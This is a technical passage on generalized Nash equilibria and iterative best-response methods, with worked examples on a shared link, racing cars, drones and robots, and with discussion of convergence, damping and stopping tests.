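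The variational equilibrium can also be unique when the GNEs are not. It is unique if F is strictly monotone, meaning that (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) > 0 for any two different joint strategies x and y. Two different variational equilibria x and y would satisfy F(x)·(y − x) ≥ 0 and F(y)·(x − y) ≥ 0. Adding these gives (F(x) − F(y))·(x − y) ≤ 0, which contradicts strict monotonicity. On the shared link, F(x) − F(y) = 2(x − y), so F is strictly monotone. Facchinei and Kanzow consider strict monotonicity a strong requirement in general. Roughly, each player must influence its own cost more than the other players do.

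Kulkarni and Shanbhag (2012), in *On the variational equilibrium as a refinement of the generalized Nash equilibrium*, give conditions that guarantee a variational equilibrium exists whenever a GNE does. When this holds, they call the variational equilibrium a refinement of the GNE. Their proof shows that a function whose zeros are the GNEs has the same Brouwer degree as a function whose zeros are the variational equilibria. The Brouwer degree counts a function's zeros with plus and minus signs.

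Without these conditions, a variational equilibrium may not exist. Facchinei and colleagues give a game in which two agents have costs −x1 and −2x2, must keep x1 + x2 at or below 1, and may choose negative amounts. Every pair (a, 1 − a) is a GNE, but the agents' multipliers are always 1 and 2, and a variational equilibrium needs them to be equal. Requiring both amounts to be nonnegative restores a variational equilibrium, at (0, 1). The shared multiplier is then 2, so the first agent takes nothing because a unit is worth only 1 to it, and the second agent takes the whole link.

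They also show that equal multipliers can be impossible when a constraint depends on a player who need not obey it. In their example, two players must keep the sum of their choices between z and 1, while a third player chooses z without having to respect that limit. The game has infinitely many equilibria, but the first two players do not have equal multipliers on both limits at any of them. Traffic rules that make only some cars responsible for avoiding contact could create the same difficulty.

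Kulkarni also compares the total benefit of the two kinds of equilibrium when players divide a limited resource. If each player's benefit depends only on its own share, every variational equilibrium achieves the highest possible total, but other GNEs can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of it. For example, if a unit is worth 1 to the first player and 100 to the second, the allocation (1, 0) is a GNE but achieves 1% of the highest possible total. If benefits also depend on other players' shares, variational equilibria can be arbitrarily inefficient too.

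### The case against

These comparisons of total benefit, and the claim that a single price is fair, depend on the units in which each player's benefit is measured. For the agents with costs −x1 and −2x2 and nonnegative amounts, multiplying the first agent's cost by 3 moves the variational equilibrium from (0, 1) to (1, 0). The first agent then gets the whole link instead of the second, although neither agent's best responses have changed.

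Hall and colleagues illustrate the problem with an example in which three electric vehicles share a limited amount of charge. They multiply the vehicles' costs by 1, 2 and 3, which could represent drivers who care about range and whose vehicles need different amounts of energy per kilometre. The variational equilibrium then shifts charge towards the less efficient vehicles. Hall and colleagues doubt that anyone would want this. They list ALGAMES and Dreves and Gerdts's work on autonomous cars among the studies that justify the variational equilibrium as fair.

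Their alternative is to choose a measure of fairness first and then find the GNE that scores best on it. One candidate is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the players' improvements over some benchmark. Multiplying a player's cost by a constant multiplies every such product by the same constant, so the selected equilibrium does not change. If the benchmark on the shared link is that both agents get nothing, this rule selects about (0.61, 0.39), with or without the doubling. The rule takes more computation because it requires a search over the whole set of GNEs. Hall and colleagues consider this tractable with one shared constraint but leave larger problems open.

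Ba and Pang (2018) conclude in *Exact Penalization of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* that a variational equilibrium does not always have a clear advantage over other GNEs, so a special focus on it is hard to justify. They acknowledge that other GNEs are harder to compute and less well understood.

There is little reason to predict that independent agents will reach the variational equilibrium. If they are at (0.7, 0.3), neither can gain by moving, and nothing makes their multipliers equal. Which equilibrium they reach may depend on something as simple as who moved first. Equal multipliers make most sense when a planner actually charges a common price and all the costs are measured in the same unit.

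A car's planner usually has neither. Its designers have to write down a cost for the other driver, and they can't learn the right scale for that cost by observing the driver's best responses, because doubling the cost would change none of them. Yet the scale affects how much the planner predicts the driver will give way.

### A race in which equal multipliers give an odd result

Pustilnik and Borrelli's *Generalized Nash Equilibrium Solutions in Dynamic Games With Shared Constraints* uses the three-car race, in which car 2 may not pass car 3, to show what equal multipliers exclude. Cars 1, 2 and 3 start at positions 0, 0.5 and 0.75, and each chooses a speed for one second. The costs are:

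- Car 1: x2 − x1 + v1²/2
- Car 2: x1 − x2 + v2²/2
- Car 3: x2 − x1 + v3²/2

Cars 1 and 2 each want to finish ahead of the other, and car 3 wants car 1 to beat car 2. (One statement of the game in the paper puts car 3's own position in its cost, but the calculations use the cost given here. The common function for this version therefore contains only v3²/2 for car 3, without the −x3.)

Car 1 chooses a speed of 1 and finishes at 1. Car 2 would like to finish at 1.5, while car 3 would save effort by staying at 0.75. At an equilibrium, cars 2 and 3 finish at the same position p, which can be anything from 0.75 to 1.5. Car 2's multiplier is 1.5 − p and car 3's is p − 0.75. Setting the multipliers equal gives p = 1.125, so car 3 drives forward and car 2 beats car 1. Car 3's cost is then about 0.20, compared with −0.25 if it had stayed at 0.75 and held car 2 there.

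Pustilnik and Borrelli call this result counterintuitive. It follows from open-loop planning. When car 3 computes its best response, it treats car 2's final position as fixed, so blocking has no benefit in that calculation. Car 3's multiplier reflects only the effort of moving forward, and equal multipliers balance that effort against car 2's goal of advancing. Even at p = 0.75, car 3 stays put only to save effort, which blocks car 2 as a side effect.

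The variational equilibrium does not minimise total cost here, because the cars' costs depend on each other's positions. The total is about 0.89 at the variational equilibrium (p = 1.125) and 0.28 at p = 0.75.

Pustilnik and Borrelli reach the other equilibria by keeping one underlying multiplier for each shared constraint and multiplying it by a positive factor for each player. They then solve the KKT conditions as a mixed complementarity problem, which pairs each unknown with an expression that must be zero when the unknown is strictly between its bounds. The expression may also be positive at the lower bound or negative at the upper bound. For a capacity limit, the multiplier has a lower bound of zero and is paired with the unused capacity, so it can be positive only when the link is full. Existing solvers can handle the modified problem without changes.

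The factors have the opposite effect to Rosen's weights. A smaller factor gives a player a smaller multiplier and brings it closer to its ideal plan, which the paper interprets as aggressiveness. Unlike Rosen's weights, the factors can differ from one constraint to the next. Only their ratios matter, so the first player's factors can all be set to 1.

An outer optimisation can then choose the factors, for example to minimise the total cost. In the three-car race, this gives p = 0.75, where car 1 wins. For the shared link, the paper reports (1/2, 1/2) as the equilibrium with the lowest total cost, but this comes from an algebra error. The total cost at (1/2, 1/2) is 0.25, twice that at (3/4, 1/4).

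### Aggressiveness in simulated races

*Non-Normalized Solutions of Generalized Nash Equilibrium in Autonomous Racing* (Pustilnik, Loquercio and Borrelli, 2025) applies the method to two cars that steer and accelerate. Each plan covers ten steps of 0.1 seconds, and the cars must stay a minimum distance apart. A single factor α multiplies all of car 2's collision multipliers, so car 2 is more aggressive than car 1 when α is below 1.

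On a straight track, the cars' paths change gradually with α. When α is close to zero, car 2 drives straight and car 1 moves out of its way. When α is very large, they swap roles. On a curved track there are two kinds of solution, depending on which car cuts the corner and which takes the wider line. The solution switches abruptly from one kind to the other at an α of about 10, so setting the multipliers equal would have given only one of them. Because the distance constraint is not convex, these solutions are only candidates for an equilibrium.

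The next experiment consisted of 100 simulated two-second races on an L-shaped track. The chasing car started 1.5 to 1.75 metres behind its opponent, but it had a higher initial speed and a top speed of 3 m/s, compared with the opponent's 2.85 m/s. Both cars replanned at every step, and the chasing car won if it overtook. It won 43% of the races when both cars used equal multipliers, and 54% when it used a factor of 0.05 for itself while the opponent still assumed equal multipliers.

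The direction of the effect is plausible, but the evidence for its size is weak. If each percentage comes from 100 independent races, the difference of 11 percentage points is only about one and a half standard errors. The comparison also covers only one track and one aggressive setting, against an opponent that never became more aggressive. Pustilnik and colleagues say that a car using the method in real time would have to identify its opponent's aggressiveness and adjust to it to avoid crashes. If both cars chose a factor of 0.05 for themselves, each would plan as if the other would give way.

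## Iterative best response, step by step

Selecting an equilibrium by its multipliers requires solving every player's KKT conditions together, whereas iterative best response (IBR) needs only a solver for one player's problem. Starting from a guess at everyone's plans, the players replace their plans with best responses to the others' plans until no plan changes. Each plan is then a best response to the others, so the joint plan is a GNE. Facchinei and Kanzow consider IBR at most a good and simple heuristic, because it is not guaranteed to converge in general.

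### Updating in turn or all at once

The inputs are a starting joint plan, a tolerance and a limit on the number of rounds. In the sequential form, each round has these steps:

1. Hold the other plans fixed, compute player 1's best response and put it into the joint plan immediately.
2. Do the same for player 2, then player 3 and so on, always using the latest version of the joint plan.
3. Apply a stopping test. If the joint plan passes, or this was the last permitted round, output it. Otherwise start another round.

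The simultaneous form computes every player's best response to the joint plan from the end of the previous round, and only then replaces all the plans together. With three players, and k for the number of completed rounds, player 2's problem in the next round is:

- Sequential: minimise θ₂(x₁ᵏ⁺¹, x₂, x₃ᵏ) over x₂ in X₂(x₁ᵏ⁺¹, x₃ᵏ)
- Simultaneous: minimise θ₂(x₁ᵏ, x₂, x₃ᵏ) over x₂ in X₂(x₁ᵏ, x₃ᵏ)

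The two forms are also called Gauss-Seidel and Jacobi, after two methods for solving linear equations. The match is exact in a case from *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks* (2026), which studies competitors who try to steer opinions in a social network. The costs are quadratic and the players have no constraints, so the equilibrium solves a linear system with one equation per player. A best response solves one player's equation for that player's own control, and a round of best responses is one step of the corresponding linear method.

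Simultaneous updates are faster on parallel hardware. If one best response takes 50 milliseconds, a sequential round with four cars takes 200, but four processors can finish a simultaneous round in 50. *Coordinated Car-following Using Distributed MPC* (2025) runs its updates in parallel across the vehicles, with a planning horizon of a few seconds.

Sequential updates have a different advantage when the constraints are shared. Nie, Tang and Xu (2020), in *The Gauss-Seidel Method for Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems of Polynomials*, point out that if the starting plan satisfies the shared constraints, every player always has an allowed plan, since each can keep its current one. This guarantee does not hold for player-specific constraints. In one of their examples, the first player moves to x1 = 2, but the second player's constraint is x1 + x2² ≤ 1. No choice of x2 satisfies it, so the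 procedure breaks down in its first round.

### Three runs on the shared link

On the shared link of capacity 1, where the agents' ideal amounts are 1 and 1/2, the first three rounds from (0, 0) are:

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential, agent 1 first | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Sequential, agent 2 first | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) | (1/2, 1/2) |
| Simultaneous | (1, 1/2) | (1/2, 0) | (1, 1/2) |

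If agent 1 goes first, the link is empty, so it takes all the capacity and leaves none for agent 2. If agent 2 goes first, it takes its ideal 1/2 and agent 1 gets the other half. These outcomes are the two ends of the line of equilibria, so the update order determines which agent bears the whole burden of the capacity limit.

In the simultaneous run, both agents see an empty link and take their ideal amounts, for a total of 1.5. Each then treats the other's amount as fixed and cuts its own amount by the whole excess. That leaves half the link unused, so both go back to their ideal amounts. This cycle repeats forever, and every second joint plan breaks the constraint.

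The starting point matters as much as the order. If agent 2 starts at some amount b between 0 and 1/2 and agent 1 goes first, agent 1 takes 1 − b, agent 2 cannot increase its amount, and the run ends at (1 − b, b). Every equilibrium on the line can therefore be reached from some starting point.

### Damping the updates

A common modification adds a proximal term, which penalises a player for moving far from its previous plan. Player i then minimises θᵢ(xᵢ, x₋ᵢ) + t‖xᵢ − xᵢᵏ‖², where xᵢᵏ is its plan from the previous round and t is a weight. Nie and colleagues allow the weight to shrink from round to round. Because the penalty's slope is zero at the previous plan, if the players' problems are convex and the plans stop changing, each plan is also a best response without the penalty.

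On the shared link, agent 1's new amount is (1 + t·x1)/(1 + t), where x1 is its old amount, or whatever agent 2 has left if that is less. Agent 2's is (1/2 + t·x2)/(1 + t), with the same limit. With agent 1 first and a start at (0, 0), the runs are:

| Round | t = 1 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1/2, 1/4) | (1/4, 1/8) |
| 2 | (3/4, 1/4) | (7/16, 7/32) |
| 3 | (3/4, 1/4) | (37/64, 37/128) |
| 4 | (3/4, 1/4) | (175/256, 81/256) |

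Both runs stop as soon as the link is full. With t = 1, this happens in the second round, when agent 1 takes exactly what is left. With t = 3, it happens in the fourth round, when agent 2 would take 175/512 but only 81/256 is left. That run ends at about (0.68, 0.32).

The run for t = 1 ends at the variational equilibrium, but only by coincidence, because the procedure never compares the agents' multipliers. If agent 2 moves first with the same weight, the run ends at (5/8, 3/8), where the multipliers are 3/4 and 1/4. A very large weight doesn't lead to the variational equilibrium either. The agents then move towards their ideal amounts in small steps, at a ratio of two to one, until the link is full near (2/3, 1/3), whichever agent moves first.

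The proximal term also makes the result depend on the units of cost. Doubling agent 2's cost has no effect on undamped IBR, but with t = 3 it moves the end point from (0.68, 0.32) to about (0.61, 0.39), because the penalty is now smaller relative to agent 2's cost.

Another way to damp the iteration is to move only part of the way to the best response. *CorleoneGame* (Sager, Plate and colleagues, 2026) does this in a solver for 25 games from biology. The solver replaces each plan u with (1 − α)u + αû, where û is the best response and α lies between 0.15 and 1. In a game between a tree that defends its leaves and an insect that times its hatching, the iteration had not settled after 200 rounds with α = 0.5, but with α = 0.2 it passed the stopping test on a coarse time grid after 40.

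The two kinds of damping can give different results. If both agents on the link update simultaneously and average with α = 1/2, they go from (0, 0) to (1/2, 1/4) and then to (5/8, 3/8), where they stay. With a proximal term of weight 1 instead, they end up alternating between (3/4, 3/8) and (5/8, 1/4), because the constraint still forces each agent to give up the whole excess, however large the penalty on moving. Averaging lets each give up half. However, averaging can fail when the constraints are not convex, because the average of a path to the left of an obstacle and a path to its right may collide with it.

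The update order, the starting point and the damping therefore determine which equilibrium the iteration reaches, though they have little to do with what the agents want. Käfer, Khalil and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Autonomous Driving*, note that their highway planner's result can depend on the starting trajectories and the order of the vehicles, and suggest random or priority-based orders as a remedy. A random order would stop the planner from always favouring the same vehicle, but it would also make the outcome of a single merge harder to predict.

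### When each best response is a trajectory

For vehicles, computing each best response means solving a constrained optimal control problem, which is to find the controls that minimise one vehicle's cost over the horizon while respecting its dynamics and all the constraints. *A Data-Driven Structural Decomposition of Dynamic Games via Best Response Maps* (Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari, 2026) identifies having to solve this problem repeatedly as the bottleneck of IBR.

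Spica, Falanga and colleagues (2018), in *A Real-Time Game Theoretic Planner for Autonomous Two-Player Drone Racing*, give a compact example. A drone chooses its positions over the next few steps to get as far along the track as possible. At every step it must:

- move no further than its top speed allows
- stay within 1.5 metres of the track's centre line
- keep at least 0.8 metres from the opponent's predicted position, which stays fixed during this solve

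The planner also rewards a drone for getting in the opponent's way, which plain IBR does not do. Because the distance rule is not convex, the planner replaces it with a linear approximation around the current guess and solves the easier problem. It repeats this around each new solution until two successive solutions are close or it reaches an iteration limit, and the result is only a local best response.

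Each best response contains these inner iterations, each round contains several best responses, and the planner restarts the whole process 20 times a second. Good initial guesses, or warm starts, save time at each level. A receding-horizon planner can reuse its previous joint plan by dropping the step it has just carried out and adding a new one at the end. Within a round, a vehicle's last trajectory is a natural first guess for its next one. Käfer and colleagues leave reuse to future work. Their planner rebuilds each vehicle's map of safe gaps from scratch at every update, although usually only a few gaps have changed.

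Sager and colleagues use a coarse solution as a warm start for a fine one. They first run IBR with 10 time intervals, then transfer the resulting controls to a grid of 40, where one solve takes 5 to 27 times as long. The fine stage needed fewer rounds than the coarse stage in 19 of the 25 games, but they did not also run the fine stage from a cold start, so the saving from the warm start is unknown. The number of players was a poor predictor of the number of rounds. The largest game, with ten players, took three coarse rounds and one fine round, while the two-player game of tree and insect took 40 and 17.

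A warm start also carries over the choice of equilibrium. If the agents on the link divided it as (0.7, 0.3) at the last planning step, undamped IBR starting from that division stays there. This mostly helps a car, because it keeps the planner from switching between going first and giving way several times a second, but a poor initial choice can also persist.

### Knowing when to stop

The easiest stopping test is to stop when the plans or the costs barely change between rounds. Käfer and colleagues stop when the sum of the vehicles' costs changes by less than a tolerance. In undamped sequential IBR with exact best responses, a round without any change proves that the joint plan is an equilibrium. A small change is much weaker evidence of this, especially with damping.

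Suppose the agents on the link start at (0, 0) and use a proximal weight of 99. After one round they are at (0.01, 0.005), so a stopping rule that ends the iteration when changes fall below 0.02 would stop there, with almost the whole link unused.

The changes can even be exactly zero. Suppose the two robots that must stay 2 metres apart are at their local equilibrium (−2, 0). Jumping to position 2 would lower robot 1's cost by 8, but the proximal term adds 16t for a move of 4 metres. If t is above 1/2, robot 1 stays where it is, and so does robot 2.

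The equilibrium gap detects both failures because it measures what the players could still gain. Its usual definition starts from the Nikaido-Isoda function, which compares a joint plan x with a list y of alternatives, one for each player:

- Ψ(x, y) = [θ₁(x₁, x₋₁) − θ₁(y₁, x₋₁)] + [θ₂(x₂, x₋₂) − θ₂(y₂, x₋₂)] + …

Each bracket is the amount by which one player would lower its cost by switching to its alternative while everyone else keeps to x. The gap at x is the largest value of Ψ(x, y) when every yᵢ is a plan that the others' current plans allow. On the link, the gap falls from 1.25 at the start to about 1.23 after the first round with weight 99. For the stuck robots, the gap is 8.

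*Topology of the Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problem* (2025) proves that, among joint plans that satisfy the constraints, the gap is zero exactly at the equilibria. The restriction to such plans matters, and *Learning Approximate Solutions to Multiparametric Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems* (2026) explicitly requires both a zero gap and satisfied constraints. At (1, 1/2), where the link is over capacity, both agents have their ideal amounts and every allowed switch would leave them worse off, so the gap is −1/2. At (0.4, 0.61), which is also over capacity, the gap is zero because agent 2 would gain 0.0121 by dropping to 1/2, while agent 1 would lose the same amount by dropping to 0.39, the most that agent 2 leaves it.

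In one of the games that Sager and colleagues solve, the possible gains were below the tolerance from round 10 onward, but the tree kept exceeding its carbon budget until round 19. A solver that checked only the gains would have stopped nine rounds too early.

The gap also depends on which alternatives y are allowed. Facchinei and Kanzow describe a second version, in which y only has to satisfy the shared constraints as a whole, and which is zero exactly at the variational equilibria. At (0.7, 0.3) the ordinary gap is zero, but the second version is 0.005, the total saving from moving 0.05 of capacity from agent 2 to agent 1. A solver that used the second version as a stopping test would therefore reject this point, even though it is a valid GNE.

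Computing the gap takes one best response per player. The simultaneous form already computes these, since every player responds to the same joint plan. In the sequential form, the joint plan changes during the round, so Sager and colleagues run a separate check after each round, which doubles the number of solves. They accept a plan if no player could gain more than 0.00002 on a normalised scale and no constraint is violated by more than a millionth.

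A gap computed with a local solver is only a lower estimate, for the same reason as one computed from a random sample of alternatives. *Learned Network Dynamics for Model Predictive Traffic Signal Control under Incidents* (2026) states this limit. Its controller visits the intersections in a fixed order, searches a limited set of candidate signal plans at each one, and adopts a candidate only if it improves the predicted result enough. If a full pass adopts no new plan, the result is an approximate equilibrium only relative to the candidates the search produced. Käfer and colleagues suggest replacing their own test with one based on what each vehicle could still gain.

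### Stopping after a few rounds

A planner on a moving vehicle often has to act before any test succeeds. Käfer and colleagues' algorithm returns the joint plan from the last permitted round. Spica and colleagues fix the number of rounds in advance, based on the available computing power, then solve the drone's own problem once more. This final solve uses the last forecast of the opponent, which would otherwise go unused, and ensures that the drone's plan respects its constraints given that forecast. The drone then carries out the beginning of its plan. The opponent's computed plan serves only as a prediction, because the drones do not communicate and each runs the whole procedure separately.

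Spica and colleagues describe the number of rounds as a setting that moves the drone's planner between two types. With no rounds, it is a pipeline planner. After one round, the forecast includes the opponent's reaction to the drone's first plan. After two, it includes the opponent's reaction to the drone's revised plan, which already accounted for the first reaction. With enough rounds, the drone's and opponent's plans may become mutual best responses.

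A one-step example from Rabbani and colleagues shows how fast this can happen. Two robots start at position 0 on a line and choose velocities v1 and v2 for one second. Robot 1 wants to reach 1 and robot 2 wants to reach −1. Both also pay for speed and for any deviation from a separation of 0.5, so a cost couples them and not a constraint. Robot 1's best response is v1 = (1 + v2)/2, and robot 2's is v2 = (v1 − 1)/2. If robot 1 is the planner and first assumes that robot 2 will stand still, it gets:

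| Rounds | Forecast of v2 | Robot 1's plan for v1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | −1/4 | 3/8 |
| 2 | −5/16 | 11/32 |
| 3 | −21/64 | 43/128 |
| Equilibrium | −1/3 | 1/3 |

Each round cuts the distance to the equilibrium by three quarters. If robot 2 moves at −1/3, the plan with no rounds gives robot 1 a cost about 18% higher than its best response. One round reduces this gap to about 1%, and two rounds to less than 0.1%. But if robot 2 stands still, the plan with no rounds is the best one, so further rounds help only to the extent that the other agent reasons as the game assumes.

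Some planners spread the rounds over time. *Coordinated Car-following Using Distributed MPC* starts each plan from zero acceleration for every vehicle. With no iterations and under some further assumptions, its controller reduces to an earlier non-iterative one. *Competitive One-Step-Ahead Control of Friedkin–Johnsen Networks* compares computing the exact equilibrium with running a single round per time step, where the controls track an equilibrium that moves as opinions change.

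On the shared link, further rounds do not correct a wrong forecast. If agent 1 forecasts that agent 2 will take 0.2, it plans to take 0.8. Agent 2's best response to 0.8 is 0.2, which matches the forecast. The same happens with any other forecast between 0 and 1/2. Suppose both agents run sequential IBR separately from (0, 0), and each puts itself first. Agent 1 arrives at (1, 0) and agent 2 at (1/2, 1/2). Each has found an exact equilibrium with a gap of zero, but if each takes the amount its own equilibrium assigns it, together they take 1.5 from a link that can carry 1.

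## When best-response iteration converges and how it fails

Even a single run of the iteration may never settle, and one that does settle may end at a joint plan that is not an equilibrium. Most runs only approach a limit without reaching it. Nie and colleagues prove that if the joint plans converge, their limit is a GNE under these conditions:

- The costs are continuous.
- Each player's feasible set is lower semicontinuous, so every option keeps a close substitute when the others' strategies change slightly.
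- Any proximal weight shrinks to zero.

To see why, suppose one player had a better option at the limit. In late rounds the other players are close to their limiting strategies, so a close substitute for that option is available, and by continuity it beats the strategy the player chose. But the player chose a best response, so no better option can exist at the limit.

One of their examples, which can be read as a robot minimizing its distance to a machine, shows what happens without lower semicontinuity. The robot's distance x1 must be at least 1 + x2 when the machine runs at power x2 > 0, but the robot may touch the machine when it is off. The machine's best response is the power (x1 − 1)/2, or zero if that is negative. If the machine starts at 0.4, the robot moves to 1.4, the machine drops to 0.2, the robot moves to 1.2, and so on. The joint plans converge to (1, 0), which is not an equilibrium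 because the machine is off and the robot could move to 0. This happens even though every step is an exact best response. The equilibrium is (0, 0).

The plans may also fail to converge but keep returning close to certain joint plans, which are then accumulation points of the run. If the set of allowed joint plans is closed and bounded, a run that stays inside it has at least one. It is tempting to treat an accumulation point as a solution, but Facchinei, Piccialli and Sciandrone (2011), in *Decomposition algorithms for generalized potential games*, show that this can be wrong even in a very simple game, which they adapt from an optimisation example by Powell. Three players each choose a number between −10 and 10, and all three have the same cost:

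- −x1x2 − x2x3 − x1x3, plus, for each player, the square of the distance by which its number lies outside the interval from −1 to 1

Let s be the sum of the other two players' numbers. A player's best response is 1 + s/2 if s is positive and −1 + s/2 if s is negative, up to the limits of ±10. From (−1.1, 1.05, −1.025), sequential best responses give:

| Player to move | s | New number |
|---|---|---|
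| 1 | 0.025 | 1.0125 |
| 2 | −0.0125 | −1.00625 |
| 3 | 0.00625 | 1.003125 |
| 1 | −0.003125 | −1.0015625 |

This continues forever, with each player jumping between about 1 and about −1. The run's six accumulation points are the combinations of 1 and −1 in which one player's sign differs from the other two. None is an equilibrium, because that player could save 5 by moving to the others' side of zero. But that player is always second in line to move, and the player ahead of it changes sign first, which removes the gain.

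### Contraction

Convergence is easiest to prove when the agents react only weakly to each other. Suppose agent 1's best response changes by at most s1 times any change in agent 2's strategy, and agent 2's changes by at most s2 times any change in agent 1's. If agent 2 is a distance e from its equilibrium strategy, agent 1's best response is at most s1·e from its own, and agent 2's next best response is at most s1·s2·e away. If s1·s2 is below 1, each round is a contraction, meaning that it shrinks the error by at least that factor. The iteration then converges from any starting point, and there is only one equilibrium. If the agents update simultaneously instead of taking turns, the iteration converges under the same condition but needs two rounds for the same reduction.

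In the spacing example from Rabbani and colleagues, with a general weight w on the cost of deviating from the target separation, the two robots' costs are:

- Robot 1: (v1 − 1)²/2 + v1²/2 + w(v1 − v2 − 1/2)²/2
- Robot 2: (v2 + 1)²/2 + v2²/2 + w(v1 − v2 − 1/2)²/2

Robot 1's best response is v1 = (1 + w/2 + w·v2)/(2 + w), so it moves by w/(2 + w) for every unit that robot 2 moves. Robot 2's best response has the same slope. The original example has w = 2. A larger weight holds the robots closer to the target separation but slows the iteration:

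| w | Slope | Error left after a round | Rounds to cut the error 100-fold | Separation at equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 25% | 4 | 0.667 |
| 18 | 0.9 | 81% | 22 | 0.526 |
| 98 | 0.98 | 96% | 114 | 0.505 |
| 998 | 0.998 | 99.6% | about 1,150 | 0.501 |

Slow contraction also makes the usual stopping test misleading. With w = 98, each round removes only 4% of the remaining error, so a robot's plan that changes by 0.001 in a round is still about 0.024 from the equilibrium.

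If the product of the best-response slopes exceeds 1, the iteration can move farther and farther from an equilibrium. Sankaranarayanan (2024), in *Best-response Algorithms for Lattice Convex-Quadratic Simultaneous Games*, gives an example in which two players choose whole numbers x and y, with costs x² − 4xy and y² − 4xy. Each player's best response is twice the other's number. If both start at 5 and update simultaneously, they go to 10, 20, 40 and so on, although (0, 0) is an equilibrium.

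The slopes of best responses are rarely available in advance, so a condition on the costs is more useful. Rabbani, Mojahed and Nazari (2026), in *Asymmetric Nash Seeking via Best–Response Maps*, require μ > L12·L2, where:

- μ is the least curvature of agent 1's cost in its own strategy
- L12 is the greatest rate at which the slope of that cost changes with agent 2's strategy
- L2 is the greatest slope of agent 2's best response

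If agent 2 moves by δ, the slope of agent 1's cost changes by at most L12·δ. Because the curvature is at least μ, agent 1 can cancel that change by moving at most L12·δ/μ. So agent 1's best response has a slope of at most L12/μ, and the condition again makes the product of the two slopes less than 1.

In this method, agent 2 gives its best response, but agent 1 only takes a small step down the slope of its own cost. For the spacing example with w = 2, the condition is 4 > 2 × 1/2, which holds comfortably. With a step size of 0.12, which gives the best guarantee, each step is guaranteed to remove at least 20% of the error and actually removes 36%. The analysis also covers an inexact model of agent 2's response, but it requires that neither agent's feasible set depends on the other agent, which excludes hard collision constraints.

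### A tight shared constraint

The slope w/(2 + w) approaches 1 as w grows, so the iteration is a contraction for every finite penalty but not for a hard constraint. If the robots must keep a separation of exactly 1/2, robot 1 must choose v2 + 1/2 and robot 2 must choose v1 − 1/2. Any pair with that separation is then an equilibrium, because neither robot can change its choice alone without violating the constraint.

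The shared link of capacity 1 behaves the same way once it is full. If agent 2 takes 0.01 more, agent 1 has to take 0.01 less. Both best responses have a slope of −1, so the product of the slopes is 1 and an error stays the same size. Sequential updates on the link therefore stop at the first division they reach, whereas simultaneous updates alternate for ever.

A better estimate of the slopes would not restore the contraction, because a contraction has exactly one fixed point and the link has a line of equilibria. Such a line is normal when two or more players share a tight constraint. A convergence proof for these games must either single out one equilibrium or not rely on contraction. *A Hierarchical Variational Inequality Approach to Generalized Nash Equilibrium Seeking* does the former. It proves convergence to a variational equilibrium in convex games with curved shared constraints,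 but the players do not compute best responses.

### Generalized potential games

The other course relies on a common function, as in a potential game. Facchinei, Piccialli and Sciandrone call a GNEP a generalized potential game if it has these two properties:

- Every player's feasible set is a slice of one closed set X of joint strategies, possibly narrowed by a closed private set. X need not be convex.
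- There is a continuous function P such that whenever a player can save an amount δ by an allowed change of its own strategy, that change lowers P by at least σ(δ).

Here σ is a fixed function that can approach zero only if δ does. This condition rules out games in which a player keeps making large savings while P hardly falls.

P is easy to find in two common cases. If each player's cost depends only on its own strategy, as on the shared link, P can be the sum of the costs. If each player's cost is a common term plus a private term, P can be the common term plus the sum of the private terms. The spacing example fits this second case because both robots have the same separation cost. Facchinei and colleagues also describe a data network in which each user sends traffic along a fixed path, the links have limited capacity, and users pay for congestion on the links they use. P is the congestion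 price summed over all the links, minus the users' benefits.

It can be much harder to tell whether a suitable P exists. In an example from Nie and colleagues, two players choose numbers between 1 and 10 with x1 ≥ x2, and their costs are x1 + x2 and −x1x2. One suitable P is x1³ − x1x2 + x1, which few people would guess. For games whose costs and constraints are polynomials, Nie and colleagues turn the search for P into a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation problem that standard software can solve. A solution proves that the game is a generalized potential game, but if the search fails, a suitable P may still exist.

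Facchinei and colleagues prove a convergence theorem for sequential best responses with a fixed proximal weight τ above zero. Suppose that:

- the game is a generalized potential game with continuous costs
- each player's own problem is convex
- the feasible sets are lower semicontinuous
- the starting plan satisfies all the constraints

Then every accumulation point is a GNE. The argument goes as follows:

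1. A player can always keep its old plan and pay no proximal penalty. If it moves a distance d instead, it must save at least τd².
2. Each saving lowers P. If the run has an accumulation point, P levels off at a finite value, so the drops in P shrink to zero. Because of σ, the savings shrink to zero too, and by step 1 so do the moves.
3. All the joint plans within a late round are therefore close together, and near an accumulation point they are all close to that point.
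4. If a player had a better option at that point, convexity would let it reduce its cost at a definite rate by moving a little towards that option. For a small enough move, the proximal penalty is smaller than the saving, so the player would have moved. This contradicts step 2.

Powell's example is a generalized potential game in which each player's problem is convex, and without the penalty it fails at step 1. Player 1's first jump, from −1.1 to 1.0125, lowers its objective by only about 0.06. Later jumps remain about 2 long even though the improvements shrink toward zero. With a penalty weight of 0.5, the first jump would add a penalty of about 2.2, so player 1 stays near −1. The other two players' values are then both negative when player 2 moves, so it moves to the negative side too. When Facchinei and colleagues ran this version, it reached the equilibrium (−10, −10, −10).

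The theorem doesn't establish how fast the iteration converges or which equilibrium it will find. It also assumes that an accumulation point exists. Sankaranarayanan's game with the doubling numbers has the common function x² − 4xy + y², but the players' numbers have no upper limit, so they keep doubling and the iteration has no accumulation point. In planning problems, limits on speed and acceleration normally prevent this.

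With only two players, the proximal term is unnecessary. Facchinei and colleagues prove that every accumulation point of undamped sequential best responses is then an equilibrium, even if the players' problems are not convex. The other conditions still apply, and each player must find its true best response. The result holds because after each update, one player has just best-responded and the other moves next. Unlike in Powell's example, a player that can improve therefore moves before anyone else can change the situation.

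### Non-convex problems and local solvers

With three or more players and non-convex problems, a fixed proximal weight can keep a player at a poor plan permanently. Facchinei and colleagues show that for any fixed weight there is a game in which this happens. They therefore reduce the weight as the players move less. After each round, the new weight is the smaller of the old weight and the largest distance any player moved, but never less than a tenth of the old weight.

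This rule lets the two robots that must stay 2 metres apart leave their local equilibrium at (−2, 0). With a weight of 1, neither robot moves in the first round, so the weight falls to 0.1. The penalty for robot 1's jump to position 2 is then 1.6, less than the 8 it saves, so robot 1 jumps and the robots reach the equilibrium (2, 0).

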